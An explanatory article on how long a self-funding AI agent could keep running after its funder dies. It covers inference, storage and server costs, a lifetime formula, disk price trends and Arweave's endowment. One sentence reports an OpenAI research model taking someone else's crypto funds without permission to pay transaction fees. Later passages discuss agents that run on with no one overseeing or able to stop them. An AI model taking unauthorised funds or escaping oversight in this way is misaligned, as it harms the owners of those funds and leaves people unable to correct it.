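# Endowments, prepaid computing and AI agents with their own wallets: how long software can outlive its funders

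## What has to be paid for when software runs unattended

An AI agent is a program that sends text to a trained AI model, treats the reply as an instruction, carries it out with whatever tools it has, and repeats. Like nearly all software on rented machines, it runs only as long as somebody pays the bills. People have proposed ways around this, including one-off payments for permanent storage, prepaid machine rentals, and agents that hold money and pay their own bills. Suppose an agent looks after an online archive and answers questions about it. The funder who set it up has died, nobody else knows the agent exists, and its account holds $10,000. How long it keeps running depends on what it has to buy, and at least as much on what kind of account the money is in.

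### The running costs

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI systems that could support themselves financially, divides an agent's operating cost into five parts: inference (running the AI model to produce output), outside tools, cloud computing and storage, cryptocurrency transaction fees, and waste from failures and retries. Splitting up the cloud item helps in judging how long an agent will last, because a server, a stored file and a domain name run out in different ways.

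| Cost | What it pays for | When payment stops |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Every call to the AI model | Calls fail, usually within minutes |
| Outside tools | Search, data feeds and other paid services | Calls fail, as with inference |
| A machine | The small server that runs the agent's own code between calls | The host suspends the server and later deletes it |
| Storage | Code, records and the agent's memory of past work | Files stay until the provider deletes them |
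| Network access and names | Traffic, and a domain name where others can find the agent | Traffic ends with the server; the name lasts to the end of its paid term |
| Transaction fees | Each payment the agent makes in cryptocurrency | No new payments; the existing balance stays put |

Failures and retries have no row because they swell all the others: an agent that gets a step wrong pays for the step again.

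Inference is the first thing to stop when the money runs out. Companies that sell access to their models commonly take payment in advance and deduct from the balance with each call. Once the credits are gone, OpenAI answers every request with an error, though it warns that its billing system can be slow to cut a customer off. *API Billing behaviour*, a forum reply from the Chinese model developer Moonshot AI, describes a delay of a few minutes while charges clear, then immediate suspension when the balance reaches zero. The server may well have weeks of paid time left at that point, in which case the agent's code would keep running but only repeat a call that fails.

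Qu and colleagues cite a figure of about a dollar an hour for one cheap set-up, built on a model called MiniMax M2.5. At that rate, $10,000 buys 10,000 hours, or a little under fourteen months of continuous running, but prepaid credits with a model company can expire sooner. Anthropic's expire after one year, with no extensions or refunds. OpenAI's standard term is also one year, and customers cannot transfer credits. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* gives a shorter term of 180 days for credits bought in Japan after November 13, 2026. An agent that spent a dollar an hour from a one-year balance of $10,000 would lose the last $1,240. OpenAI might not allow a balance that large anyway, since it limits how much each account can hold at one time based on the customer's record of use and payment. Automatic top-ups would not keep the agent running for long after its funder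 died, because they charge a payment card that would soon stop working.

Transaction fees are small, but a program that can't pay them may be unable to pay for anything else. A blockchain (the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency) usually takes its fee in one particular coin, so a program can hold $10,000 in another coin and be unable to move any of it. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that one of OpenAI's research models lacked money for fees while testing a trading app in June 2026 and used someone else's without permission.

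### Stored data and running programs

Long-lived arrangements are most developed for storage, but storage alone doesn't keep an agent running. The agent's code, its memory and even the weights of an AI model (the numbers that training produced) can sit intact in an archive for decades, but nothing happens until somebody loads them onto a machine and pays for the computing. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design about agents whose owners die, makes the same distinction between software that outlives its authors as an inert object, which has always been possible, and software that outlives them and still acts, which would be new.

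Software costs money to store even when it isn't running. *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (Rosenthal, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2012) observes that paper survives a good deal of neglect, whereas bits need continual care and therefore continual funding. Disks wear out, and somebody has to buy new ones and copy the data across. Those purchases come years apart, while a running agent is billed by the hour.

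Writers disagree about whether an agent that runs out of money is finished or only paused. In the Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent*, an entry on programs that earn enough to cover their own expenses, the server company deletes the account, and the agent with it, when the balance runs out. Hu and Fangting hold that an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt but cannot die, because it freezes when it cannot pay for its next transaction and anyone can revive it, even decades later, by topping up its balance.

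Each account is true of a different part of the agent. Records on a blockchain last as long as the blockchain does, but anything stored only on the rented server is lost with it. In most cases, reviving the agent would also take more than adding money to its account. If the server is gone, somebody must find the code and start it on a new server, and the code must then reach a model that still responds as the old one did. Companies retire their models, so even a perfectly preserved agent could end up calling a model that is no longer available.

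### Three ways to keep paying

In *Talk at Fall 2012 CNI* (2012), the computer scientist David Rosenthal described three ways to pay for long-term digital storage. A library can rent space by the month, make the material earn money, as Google does by selling advertisements in Gmail, or endow the data with a lump sum. An agent without a funder has much the same options, except that it must pay any rent from money left behind.

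The simplest way to fund unattended software is with a prepaid balance, a fixed sum that earns no return and shrinks with use. This requires no investments or customers, and anyone can estimate in advance when the money will run out.

An endowment is money set aside to cover a cost for a very long time through investment returns, falling prices or both. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) imagine an agent that carries out a dead person's wishes and never spends more than the yield on its funds, so that it would decline gradually instead of stopping one day. They contrast it with the chatbots that companies already sell as likenesses of the dead, which vanish when a server bill goes unpaid. Under this rule, the agent with $10,000 would have $400 a year to spend at a 4% return, enough to run for about an hour a day at a dollar an hour. That may be plenty for tending an archive,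 but it would be far too little for a service that people expect to answer at any time.

Alternatively, the agent can earn money. Qu and colleagues require its expected revenue over some period to at least equal its operating costs over the same period. One agent they cite wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and took in about $200 in a week. At a dollar an hour, a week of operation costs $168, so $200 would just cover it, if the income lasted and the writing cost no more than that. One good week is weak evidence that the income would last, and the money came through a publishing platform, which can close an account. Qu and colleagues also cite the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, on which a leading agent completed 2.5% of the work successfully. That result dates from 2025, and agents have become far more capable since. Their other complaint, which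 has less to do with capability, is that few tests measure what an agent spends as well as what it earns.

Some developers build the need to pay into the software itself. Conway Research publishes an open-source agent, the Automaton, under the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to the cryptocurrency newsletter Bankless, the program checks its balance at intervals, cuts its spending when funds are low and halts at zero. Rosenthal thought archives could not support themselves through earnings, because hardly anyone looks at archived material. An agent can sell a wider range of things, but demand for them can still disappear, and once the funder is gone, nobody is there to give it a different kind of work.

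### Wallets, coins and smart contracts

All three methods need an account that can still make payments after the funder dies. Ordinary bank accounts are poorly suited to this because banks require a customer with a legal identity, which a program does not have, and generally freeze the account when they learn that the customer has died. Cryptocurrency comes up so often in this subject because it does not require such a customer.

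A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep jointly, under rules that let them agree on its contents with no one in charge. A coin is a tradable unit on that ledger. Owning a bitcoin simply means being the recipient address in a correctly signed message on the Bitcoin blockchain, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the two fields. Transferring the coin requires another signed message.

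The signature comes from a private key, which is a long secret number. A wallet is that key, or the software that holds it. Any person or program with the key can spend the coins without an identity check. If the only copy of the key is lost, nobody can spend them.

Most coins fluctuate in price, which makes them awkward for paying bills in dollars. A stablecoin is a coin whose issuer promises to keep it at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The issuer is typically a company with reserves in banks. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, the two best-known issuers, can freeze coins and do so when authorities ask them to enforce sanctions. An agent that holds stablecoins instead of bitcoin is therefore less exposed to price changes, but the issuer could freeze its money.

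A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and releases funds by fixed rules. For example, it might release $100 a month to a server company until the money runs out. Hu and Fangting stress that even the people who wrote it cannot recall it once it is in place. A smart contract is much simpler than an AI agent. It contains no language model, and it runs only when someone sends it a transaction and pays the fee, so a person or another program has to trigger even the monthly $100 payment.

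### Where the idea came from

Librarians and university computing staff were the first to work on this problem, for stored data. Research grants last a few years, and funders had begun to expect that the results would stay available much longer. Goldstein and Ratliff (2010), in *DataSpace*, proposed that Princeton University charge researchers a single fee at the time of deposit, which they summed up as "Pay Once, Store Forever". Disk prices had been falling for decades. If each replacement disk costs much less than the one before, the total cost of all future replacements is finite, and the university can collect it at the start. The fee came to $6 per gigabyte, including tape backups. Their answer to what would happen if the researcher died was "Nothing", because the university would go on storing and sharing the data.

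Goldstein and Ratliff's fee depended more on Princeton's support than on the arithmetic. They left out staff and buildings, reasoning that grant overheads or central funds could cover them. They also promised only to keep the bits, not to convert files to newer formats. Later services, such as the blockchain-based storage network Arweave, sell permanent storage for one payment without a university's backing.

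The idea of a program with its own money came out of the early Bitcoin community. The Bitcoin Wiki credits a forum user called julz with first describing it, in 2011, and the developer Gregory Maxwell with developing it in the same discussion. Maxwell's essay *StorJ* (2011) describes a file-hosting service with no staff. A user sends enough coins for at least 24 hours of storage and one download, and each day and each transferred byte reduces the balance. When the balance turns negative, downloads stop, and if it stays negative too long, the program deletes the file. Anyone may pay to keep a file online. The program uses its income to pay for its own server and name, and for new copies of itself when business is good.

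Maxwell conceded that such a program could not find new hosting companies by itself, because AI was not powerful enough, and supposed that it would buy the knowledge from people. The developer Mike Hearn discussed the idea in a 2013 talk, and Vitalik Buterin, who later co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, wrote about it as the "decentralised autonomous corporation". These programs would have to keep running, unlike the stored data in Princeton's proposal, and would rely on customers instead of an endowment. In 2011, nobody could count on the price of running a server falling to almost nothing.

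### What goes when the bill goes

For most software, the monthly bill is also a crude safeguard. Someone sees the charge and can ask whether the program is still worth having, and if no one is left to ask, the card fails and the program stops. This works even if nobody remembers that the program exists.

People do forget about agents they have set up. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over twelve weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, yet they kept their passwords and connections. That figure probably overstates how many are abandoned, because Arrakis sells protection against this risk and some of the agents run only once a quarter. The 44% that had not run in 180 days are harder to explain by quarterly schedules. Roughly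 a quarter of the dormant agents would still start if an outsider sent an unsigned web request. The companies that own these agents can still switch them all off once somebody notices.

An agent with its own money and no funder may have no one watching what it does and correcting it. Hu and Fangting point out that the funder supplied this oversight as well as cash, and that on a blockchain nothing marks the moment when it ends. Allen and colleagues consider it an open research question how to detect and shut down a harmful agent on infrastructure where no single party has the authority to intervene. Most agents are nowhere near that situation. Qu and colleagues, who rank agents by independence, note that an agent that pays all its own bills still stops when its host shuts down the server, whatever its balance.

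Anyone who wants to know how long the agent with $10,000 will really run has these questions to answer, and the later ones depend on the earlier:

1. How many years does the sum cover at today's prices, and how much do investment returns and falling prices add?
2. Can one payment keep the agent's code and memory in storage, and for how long?
3. How far ahead can anyone pay for a machine, and what would end the rental early?
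4. Which price of inference applies to this agent, and how fast is it falling?
5. With the funder gone, who or what can still spend the money?
6. What could stop the agent while there is money left?
7. Given all that, how many years of inference does the sum buy?

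## Calculating how long a fixed sum lasts

The quickest way to estimate how long the money will last is to divide the amount available by the present yearly cost. The result is the agent's cover, in years. The agent with $10,000 that spends a dollar an hour, or $8,760 a year, has a cover of 1.14 years. If it ran for only an hour a day, it would cost $365 a year and have a cover of about 27 years.

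The cover would equal the agent's lifetime if prices stayed constant and the money earned nothing. A short formula allows for price changes and investment returns, as long as both occur at steady rates.

### Log rates

If a price halves one year and doubles the next, it ends where it started, but the percentage changes, −50% and +100%, add up to +50%. Log rates add up to zero in this case. The log rate of a price fall is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the old price to the new one, so a halving counts as ln 2, or 0.69, and a doubling as −0.69. Small log rates are close to ordinary percentages. For example, a price that falls at a log rate of 0.07 a year drops by 6.8% a year.

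The formula needs two such rates: d, the rate at which the agent's running cost falls, and r, the return on its money. Both must be in plain dollars or both adjusted for inflation. Their sum is the same either way, because inflation raises r in plain dollars by as much as it lowers d.

r is fairly low for safe investments. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026), ten-year US government bonds yielded 2.92% after inflation on November 16, 2026, up from 2.63% ten days earlier. Bitcoin's protocol pays holders no interest, so an agent that keeps bitcoin can gain only if the price rises.

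### The lifetime formula

Call the money F and the present yearly cost c. After t years of falling prices, the agent's yearly cost is c · e^(−dt), where e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. Money reserved today for a later bill grows in the meantime, so each dollar due in t years requires only e^(−rt) dollars now. Multiplying the two gives the amount, in today's money, that a year of running will take at time t:

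c · e^(−dt) · e^(−rt) = c · e^(−gt), where g = d + r

The rate of return and the rate at which prices fall affect how long the money lasts only through their sum. Money that earns nothing while prices fall at a rate of 0.05 lasts as long as money that earns 0.05 while prices stay constant.

The cost of running for T years is the area under this curve from now until T, which integration gives as:

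c · (1 − e^(−gT)) / g

The money runs out when this total reaches F. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives e^(−gT) = 1 − gF/c. Taking logarithms then gives the lifetime:

**T = −ln(1 − gF/c) / g**

If g is zero, the formula would divide by zero, but in that case the lifetime is simply the cover.

Retirement planners use the same equation with r alone, since they do not expect a retiree's living costs to fall. Kaplan (2023), in *Solving the Retirement Equations, Part I*, takes it from the finance professor Moshe Milevsky and notes that only the ratio of spending to savings matters. An agent with $10,000 and a yearly bill of $1,000 therefore lasts as long as one with $10 million and a yearly bill of $1 million. *How Long Will My Number Last?* (2012), a book chapter that traces the method to the medieval mathematician Fibonacci, calculates that the savings of a retiree who has $300,000,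 spends $30,000 a year and earns 3% after inflation will last 11.9 years.

### When the money never runs out

The total cost never exceeds c/g, however large T becomes, so a sum F of at least c/g lasts forever. Equivalently, the money never runs out if g is at least 1 divided by the cover, F/c. The table gives the lifetime in years for three values of the cover.

| g | Cover of 5 | Cover of 10 | Cover of 20 |
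|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 (prices rise about 22% a year, no return) | 3.5 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.03 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 30.5 |
| 0.07 | 6.2 | 17.2 | Forever |
| 0.10 | 6.9 | Forever | Forever |
| 0.20 | Forever | Forever | Forever |

With a cover of 10, the lifetime rises slowly at first as g increases, then very steeply, reaching 25.6 years at a g of 0.09 and 46.5 years at 0.099. Near the threshold, an error in g too small to detect in a few years of price data changes the lifetime by decades.

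When cover is low, g makes little difference unless it is very large. The agent that runs around the clock has a cover of 1.14, so a g of 0.07 would let it run less than three weeks longer. To run forever without any return on its money, it would need its costs to fall by 58% a year. Whether inference prices fall that fast depends on which price one tracks. The agent that runs an hour a day needs a g of only 0.037 to run forever. The storage network Arweave relies on the same condition, but its threshold is a 0.5% yearly fall in storage costs, which corresponds to a cover of 200.

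### Why early shocks matter most

If all prices double on the agent's first day and then fall as before, its cover drops from 10 to 5 and, at a g of 0.07, its lifetime drops from 17.2 years to 6.2. If the doubling comes after ten years instead, the agent lasts 13.2 years in total, and if it comes after fifteen, 16.1. A later doubling shortens the agent's lifetime less because the agent has already paid more of its bills; by year fifteen it has paid most of them.

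A fund that meets the forever condition can still run out after an early shock. A cover of 10 with a g of 0.12 meets the condition comfortably, but if prices double at the start, the money lasts 7.6 years. If prices doubled in year fourteen instead, the fund would still last forever, because its cover would have grown to about 17 by then, and half of that is still enough.

Retirement researchers have found the same pattern with investment losses. Morningstar's *The State of Retirement Income* (2025) simulated retirees who held only stocks. Of those who ran out of money within 30 years, nearly 70% had investments that lost value over the first five years. Of all those whose investments gained value over the first five years, only about 4% ran out later.

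Early price rises have done similar damage in real life. Morningstar calculates that someone who retired in 1966 with 60% of their savings in stocks and the rest in bonds, and spent 5% of the starting sum each year, adjusted for inflation, would have run out of money after 19 years. Prices rose by more than 25% in the first five. People who retired in 1977 and 1978 faced inflation more than twice as high, but would still have had money after 30 years because stocks rose so much in the 1980s and 1990s.

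### Costs that do not fall

So far, every cost has fallen at the same rate. Now suppose an agent has $10,000 that earns no return, and spends $900 a year on inference and $100 on a small server and a domain name. The $100 is its floor cost, which does not fall when inference gets cheaper. If the whole $1,000 fell at a log rate of 0.10, the money would last forever. If only the inference cost falls at that rate, the money lasts 21 years.

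The inference bills can never total more than $9,000, but the floor cost adds another $100 every year. Faster progress in AI can extend the agent's life only to a limit. The agent would last about 87 years if the price of inference halved every year, and exactly 100 years, the money divided by the floor cost, if inference were free from the first day. Without an investment return, any cost that never falls makes the lifetime finite.

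A return changes this, because it helps cover the floor cost too. A return of 0.03 would stretch the 21 years to about 85, and at 0.035 the money would last forever. To last forever, the fund needs at least $900 divided by d + r for inference, plus $100 divided by r for the floor.

A cost that falls slowly has a similar but weaker effect. Goldstein and Ratliff, who set Princeton's single fee for permanent storage, expected to replace disks every four years, starting at $1.81 per gigabyte, with prices falling by 20% a year. At that rate, all the disks they would ever need would cost $3.07 per gigabyte. Tape backups started at only $0.24 a year, about half the yearly cost of the disks, but they expected that price to fall by just 10% a year, which brought the total for backups to $2.40. Eventually, the slowest-falling cost makes up nearly the whole bill. For the agent with $10,000, the floor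 cost starts as a tenth of the bill and is almost half of it by the time the money runs out.

Goldstein and Ratliff argued that even staff costs fall per gigabyte, because each administrator looks after more and more data. A university can spread its costs this way as its archive grows, but a single agent that already rents the smallest server on sale can't.

It is also easy to take d from the wrong price, because the price the agent pays may fall much more slowly than the prices its provider pays. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the prices of four large cloud storage services had dropped by at most 3% a year up to 2012, while disk prices had dropped by at least 30% a year over three decades. They blamed the cost of leaving, arguing that Amazon had little reason to cut its prices when customers had to pay more than a month's storage charges to move their data out.

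### From a single date to a probability

The formula assumes that d and r stay the same for the agent's whole life, which is doubtful for several reasons. One is that price trends slow down or stop. Open Planets Foundation's *Archival Institutions and the Endowment Model* argues that too many endowment plans assume storage costs will fall forever, when exponential trends always level off. For the agent with a cover of 10 and a g of 0.12, if all of the 0.12 came from falling prices and the fall stopped after ten years, the money would last about 24 years instead of forever.

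Even a trend that continues is hard to project far ahead. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts against the actual costs of 53 technologies. They found that costs behave like a random walk with a trend, so each year's surprise has a lasting effect on the cost, and later surprises add to it. Trends also differ widely between technologies. Solar panels became about 10% cheaper each year from 1980, whereas the inflation-adjusted price of coal showed no long-term fall in 150 years.

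*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) gives a formula for the resulting error. The expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, measured in logarithms, grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where m is the number of past yearly price changes used in the estimate. The first term comes from unpredictable future price changes, and the second from error in the estimated trend. For a ten-year forecast, the sum is 15 with twenty years of data and 30 with five. Inference has a short price history, so the second term is large when forecasting an AI agent's costs. Long forecasts can still be useful. Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

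The formula can also be wrong because returns vary from year to year, even if their average is known. In *Is Your Standard of Living Sustainable during Retirement?*, Milevsky and Robinson consider savings with a cover of 14, held in stocks that return an average of 8% a year after inflation. That is above the threshold of about 7% for this cover, so by the formula the money lasts forever. But stock returns vary a great deal, and with realistic variation Milevsky and Robinson calculate a 67% chance that the money runs out some day. One reason is that recovering from a loss takes a larger percentage gain: after a fall of 20%, savings must rise by 25% to recover.

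Planners deal with this by simulation. A computer draws a return and a price change for the first year from a range of plausible values, updates the balance, and repeats this each year until the money or the period runs out. It does this thousands of times with new draws, and the share of runs that end at zero is an estimate of the probability of running out. Rosenthal, who recommended this approach for archives, called using a single interest rate "just wrong" and thought the same of a single rate of price decline.

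Morningstar runs 1,000 such paths over 30 years and finds the highest spending rate that leaves money at the end of at least 900 of them. For 2025, that rate was 3.9% of the starting sum each year, adjusted for inflation, which is a cover of about 26. The rate depends heavily on the ranges used. Morningstar's estimate has moved between 3.3% and 4.0% since 2021, and with historical returns instead of its forecasts, a portfolio of half stocks and half bonds would support 4.4%.

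A small change in the size of a fund can greatly change the probability that it runs out. When Rosenthal and colleagues simulated an endowment for storing data, its chance of lasting a century went from zero to certainty as the endowment grew by only about 10%. The change was more gradual when storage prices fell slowly. None of these simulations includes the chance that an agent stops while it still has money.

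Most of them also assume spending never adapts. Morningstar found that retirees who cut back in bad years could withdraw 5.7% of their savings in the first year instead of 3.9%. An agent could similarly run for fewer hours when prices rise, but it could not spend less than its floor cost.

### Holding, investing or buying years of service

A funder also has to decide what form to leave the money in. If the agent holds cash and pays its bills as they arrive, the money will run out sooner if prices rise and last longer if they fall. The agent can move to a cheaper provider, but the cash earns nothing.

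Investing the money earns a return but risks an early loss. A funder can avoid most of that risk by buying inflation-protected government bonds, some of which mature each year to pay that year's bills. Morningstar calculates that in September 2025 a 30-year set of these bonds would have supported spending of 4.5% a year, compared with 3.9% from a mixed portfolio, but would have left nothing at the end. Because the bonds track general consumer prices, they would not help much if only computing became more expensive. Someone with a legal identity also has to own them.

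The remaining option is to prepay for several years of service. The provider then absorbs any price rise and keeps the savings from any fall. At a g of 0.07, five years of service are worth only 4.2 times today's yearly price, so a buyer who expects prices to fall should want a discount. Providers don't always give one. Duke Digital Repository's *Pricing for Storage in the DDR* lists $0.282 per gigabyte for one year and $1.41 for five, exactly five times as much. Storage without an end date costs $7.05 per gigabyte, or 25 times the yearly price. That fee alone can fund the storage indefinitely only if the university's g is at least 0.04.

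If costs rise far enough, the provider may be unable to honor the deal, so a price rise can still affect a customer who paid in advance. Rosenthal and colleagues warn that a storage service that has been too optimistic about future prices and interest rates can no longer afford to keep the data. Some providers promise less for this reason or similar ones. MSU Data Hub, a storage service at Michigan State University, guarantees its free archive space for at least seven years and describes anything longer as a goal.

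Prepaid credit with an AI company offers much less protection than it seems to. The credit is fixed in dollars, so if the price of inference doubles, it buys half as much and lasts half as long at the same rate of use. The customer may also lose the credit if it expires or the company fails.

A funder can also combine these options. Suppose an agent with a cover of 10 and a g of 0.07 prepays for its first three years at today's price. If prices then fall as expected, it lasts 16.3 years, compared with 17.2 without prepaying. If prices double just after the purchase, it lasts 8.1 years, compared with 6.2 without prepaying.

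A funder who prepays floor costs, such as a domain name or a small server, gives up only the return on that money, because these services are not getting cheaper. Prepaying for inference also means missing any later fall in its price. A funder who expects inference to become much cheaper would therefore do best to prepay the floor costs as far ahead as reliable providers allow and keep the rest of the money for inference.

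## Paying once to store code and data

People have tried harder to cover storage with a single payment than any other cost an agent leaves behind. Universities have offered their researchers storage for a one-time fee, and the storage network Arweave sells it to anyone on the same terms. Whether the fee is large enough depends mainly on the Kryder rate, the yearly rate at which the cost of storing a given amount of data falls.

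### Rosenthal's endowment model

Rosenthal ran simulations with colleagues and also published a simplified model that archivists can adjust to their own costs. It calculates the endowment that, invested at interest, would pay to keep one terabyte on disk for 100 years, which he treats as forever. The user sets four groups of parameters.

| Group | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Disks | Price, capacity, yearly growth in capacity, years before replacement, share that fail each year |
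| Racks | Cost of servers and networking per disk slot, yearly fall in that cost, years before replacement |
| Running costs | Labor and power per slot, yearly rise in that cost, number of copies |
| Finance | Yearly return on the unspent money, after inflation |

In this model, the price of a disk stays the same after inflation, but its capacity grows each year. Racks, labor and power are priced per disk slot, so denser disks also lower their cost per terabyte. If disks stop getting denser, these costs per terabyte will stop falling, while wages and electricity prices may keep rising.

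The disks alone show how much the Kryder rate matters. Suppose a funder replaces a disk every four years for a century and earns 3% a year after inflation on the money set aside. The sum needed at the start, as a multiple of the price of the first disk, is:

| Kryder rate | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 8.5 |

A drop in the Kryder rate from 30% to 20% raises the required endowment by about a quarter, but a drop from 10% to zero more than triples it. Rosenthal and colleagues found a curve of the same shape in their fuller simulation. Past Kryder rates lay on the flat part of the curve, where a poor forecast did little harm, but the researchers expected future rates to lie on the steep part.

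They also tested what happens if disk prices double for a year and then resume their fall. The spike hardly changed the required endowment when prices were otherwise falling fast, but raised it a lot when they were falling slowly. A spike in the fourth year, when the disks were due for replacement, raised it most.

The simplified model leaves out the cost of taking data in (ingest) and of providing access to it later. Rosenthal's rule of thumb is that ingest makes up half of the lifetime cost of preserving data, storage a third and access a sixth, so the full cost is three times the model's result. An agent's funder can pay for ingest while alive, but access continues after the funder's death and, by this rule, costs half as much as storage. The rule comes from archives that few people read, so it probably understates the cost for an agent that consults its own records all day.

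### Disk prices since 2010

The long fall in disk prices began to slow in 2010. The next year, floods in Thailand destroyed about 40% of the world's disk manufacturing capacity, and prices doubled almost overnight. By 2014, according to Rosenthal, disk storage cost more than seven times what it would have if the old trend had continued.

Rosenthal and colleagues had reasons to expect a lasting slowdown. Two manufacturers, Western Digital and Seagate, had gained more than 85% of the market and could keep more of any savings as profit. The industry's next recording method, which heats the disk surface with a laser, was also proving much harder to build than planned. Manufacturers were only starting to deploy it in 2025, 23 years after Seagate first demonstrated it (Rosenthal, *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead*, 2025). Data density on disks was growing by 8% a year, which makes storage about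 7% cheaper each year if the price of a disk stays constant.

Prices have since gone up. In September 2025 Western Digital was raising the price of every hard drive it sold, and buyers of the largest drives were waiting more than a year for delivery, because companies building AI data centers wanted so many of them. Shop prices for 12 popular models then rose by an average of 46% in four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hard drive prices have surged by an average of 46% since September*, which relied mainly on European prices. Engadget's *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* reports that a typical 4-terabyte drive went from about $120 to $240 in a year. Loynds (2026), in *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled*, warned in November that disrupted helium supplies could push prices higher still.

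Large buyers negotiate contracts each quarter and have faced smaller increases. Liang's *WD says 2026 capacity sold out* reported a rise of about 4% for the last quarter of 2025. TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported a fifth consecutive quarterly increase by June, and GMT8 Press (2026) put that increase at 10%. A 4% quarterly rise compounds to 17% a year, and a 10% rise to 46%. For now, the Kryder rate is well below zero even for large buyers.

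Other storage media don't help much. TrendForce's *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 3Q26* reports that prices for the flash drives used in data centers rose another 20–25% in the third quarter of 2026, and that the cheaper kind of flash costs 15 times as much per gigabyte as disk. In early 2025, a Western Digital speaker put the ratio at six. Tape density is still rising by 27% a year, but tape makes up only about 7% of the storage market. DNA storage, which some researchers hope will replace tape, is more than ten million times too expensive.

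The shortage may pass, as the one after the floods did. Between 2013 and 2017, the price the backup company Backblaze paid for disks fell by about half, or 16% a year. But an archive that has to replace its disks during a shortage still pays the high price. 404 Media's *The AI Hard Drive Shortage* describes the Internet Archive, Wikimedia and academic archivists struggling to find drives or paying very high prices for them.

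### How Arweave sets its fee

Arweave, launched in 2018, is a blockchain designed mainly to store files. Thousands of uploads can share a single entry on its ledger. Miners, who run the network's computers, earn its coin, AR, by keeping copies of the data. Williams, Kedia and colleagues (2023) explain in *Arweave* how an uploader pays miners with a single fee.

The software has no list of disk prices. It works out the cost of storage from what miners accept, by dividing the coins they earned over the past six weeks by the storage they provided. The result is a cost per gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes) for each block, which is a batch of new entries that the network adds to the ledger about every two minutes. It then charges for 20 copies over 200 years:

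fee = 20 copies × 200 years × 262,800 blocks a year × size × cost per gibibyte per block

Uploaders do not need to hold AR, because companies that bundle many uploads accept other kinds of payment and convert them to AR. A small part of the fee, around 15% according to DEXTools' *What Is Arweave?*, goes immediately to the miner who adds the upload to the ledger. The rest goes into the endowment, a shared pool of coins. *The Endowment Fund*, a page in Arweave's developer documentation, explains that the network's rules control this pool, so no company or committee can spend it.

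CoinClear, a site that rates cryptocurrencies, estimates the total price at $5–8 per gibibyte. The agent with $10,000 could store its code and a few gibibytes of records for less than $50. Storing the weights of a large AI model would cost far more. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 930 gibibytes at one byte per parameter, which would cost roughly $4,700 to $7,500 to store. The fee covers only what the agent uploads that day, so an agent that adds to its memory has to pay again for each new record.

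Arweave's endowment breaks even if storage costs fall 0.5% a year, because the fee covers 200 years of storage at current prices. After paying for the first year, the endowment has enough left for 199. If storage then gets 0.5% cheaper, the same coins buy 199 ÷ 0.995 = 200 years. AR, like bitcoin, earns no interest that could add to the endowment.

### How the network checks that miners still hold the data

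Miners are paid only if they can show that they have the data. The process goes like this:

1. The uploader's software cuts the file into chunks of 256 kibibytes and computes a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if the chunk changes. It combines these into a single fingerprint, which goes on the ledger. Anyone can later use this to check whether a chunk is genuine.
2. About once a second, the software produces a new random number that nobody could have known earlier. It selects a stretch of 400 chunks in each 3.6-tebibyte section that a miner holds, and another 400 from anywhere in the whole dataset.
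3. Each selected chunk that the miner can read works like a lottery ticket. On average, somebody wins every two minutes, publishes the winning chunk as proof and collects the reward.

Miners earn more by holding the whole dataset than by holding several copies of one part, because half of the tickets can come from anywhere in the dataset. A miner who already has nearly all of it gains about three times as much by adding a missing section as by duplicating one.

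To stop miners from keeping one copy and claiming to have several, the software makes them scramble each copy with a different key, using a process that takes a lot of computing. Williams and colleagues calculate that scrambling chunks only when a check comes up would cost about 19 times as much as storing them. They also calculate that a miner who claimed 20 copies but held 19 would win every 126 seconds on average instead of every 120, and would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of going undetected for two weeks.

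The checks are strong evidence of how much data miners hold in total, but weak evidence that they hold any particular file. One chunk is about a fifteen-millionth of a section, so a miner who deleted it would lose almost no income. Miners can also refuse to store content they consider unlawful or inappropriate. The 20 copies covered by the fee are therefore an average across the network, and a file could have fewer by chance or because miners object to it.

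### What miners live on

Besides payments from the endowment, miners receive newly created coins and fees from new uploads. After each block, the software estimates the cost of storing 20 copies of the whole dataset and subtracts this other income. The endowment pays any remaining cost.

The software estimates the cost of storage from miners' earnings, so the endowment in effect starts paying when the number of copies falls below 20. Suppose miners earn 100 coins a day from fees and new coins, and hold 40 copies of everything. The software then estimates that each copy costs 2.5 coins a day. Twenty copies would cost 50, which is less than miners already earn, so the endowment pays nothing. If miners leave and only ten copies remain, the estimate rises to ten coins per copy. Twenty copies would then cost 200, so the endowment adds 100 coins a day, which may attract miners back.

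Miners have not needed the endowment so far. Permaweb Journal, published by AR.IO, a company that sells services on Arweave, reported that the endowment had not paid out any coins in the network's first seven years or so. Wang, in an article on the same formula, writes that its result has always been negative, so the endowment has only grown. Block explorers (websites that display a blockchain's records) such as ViewBlock show its current size.

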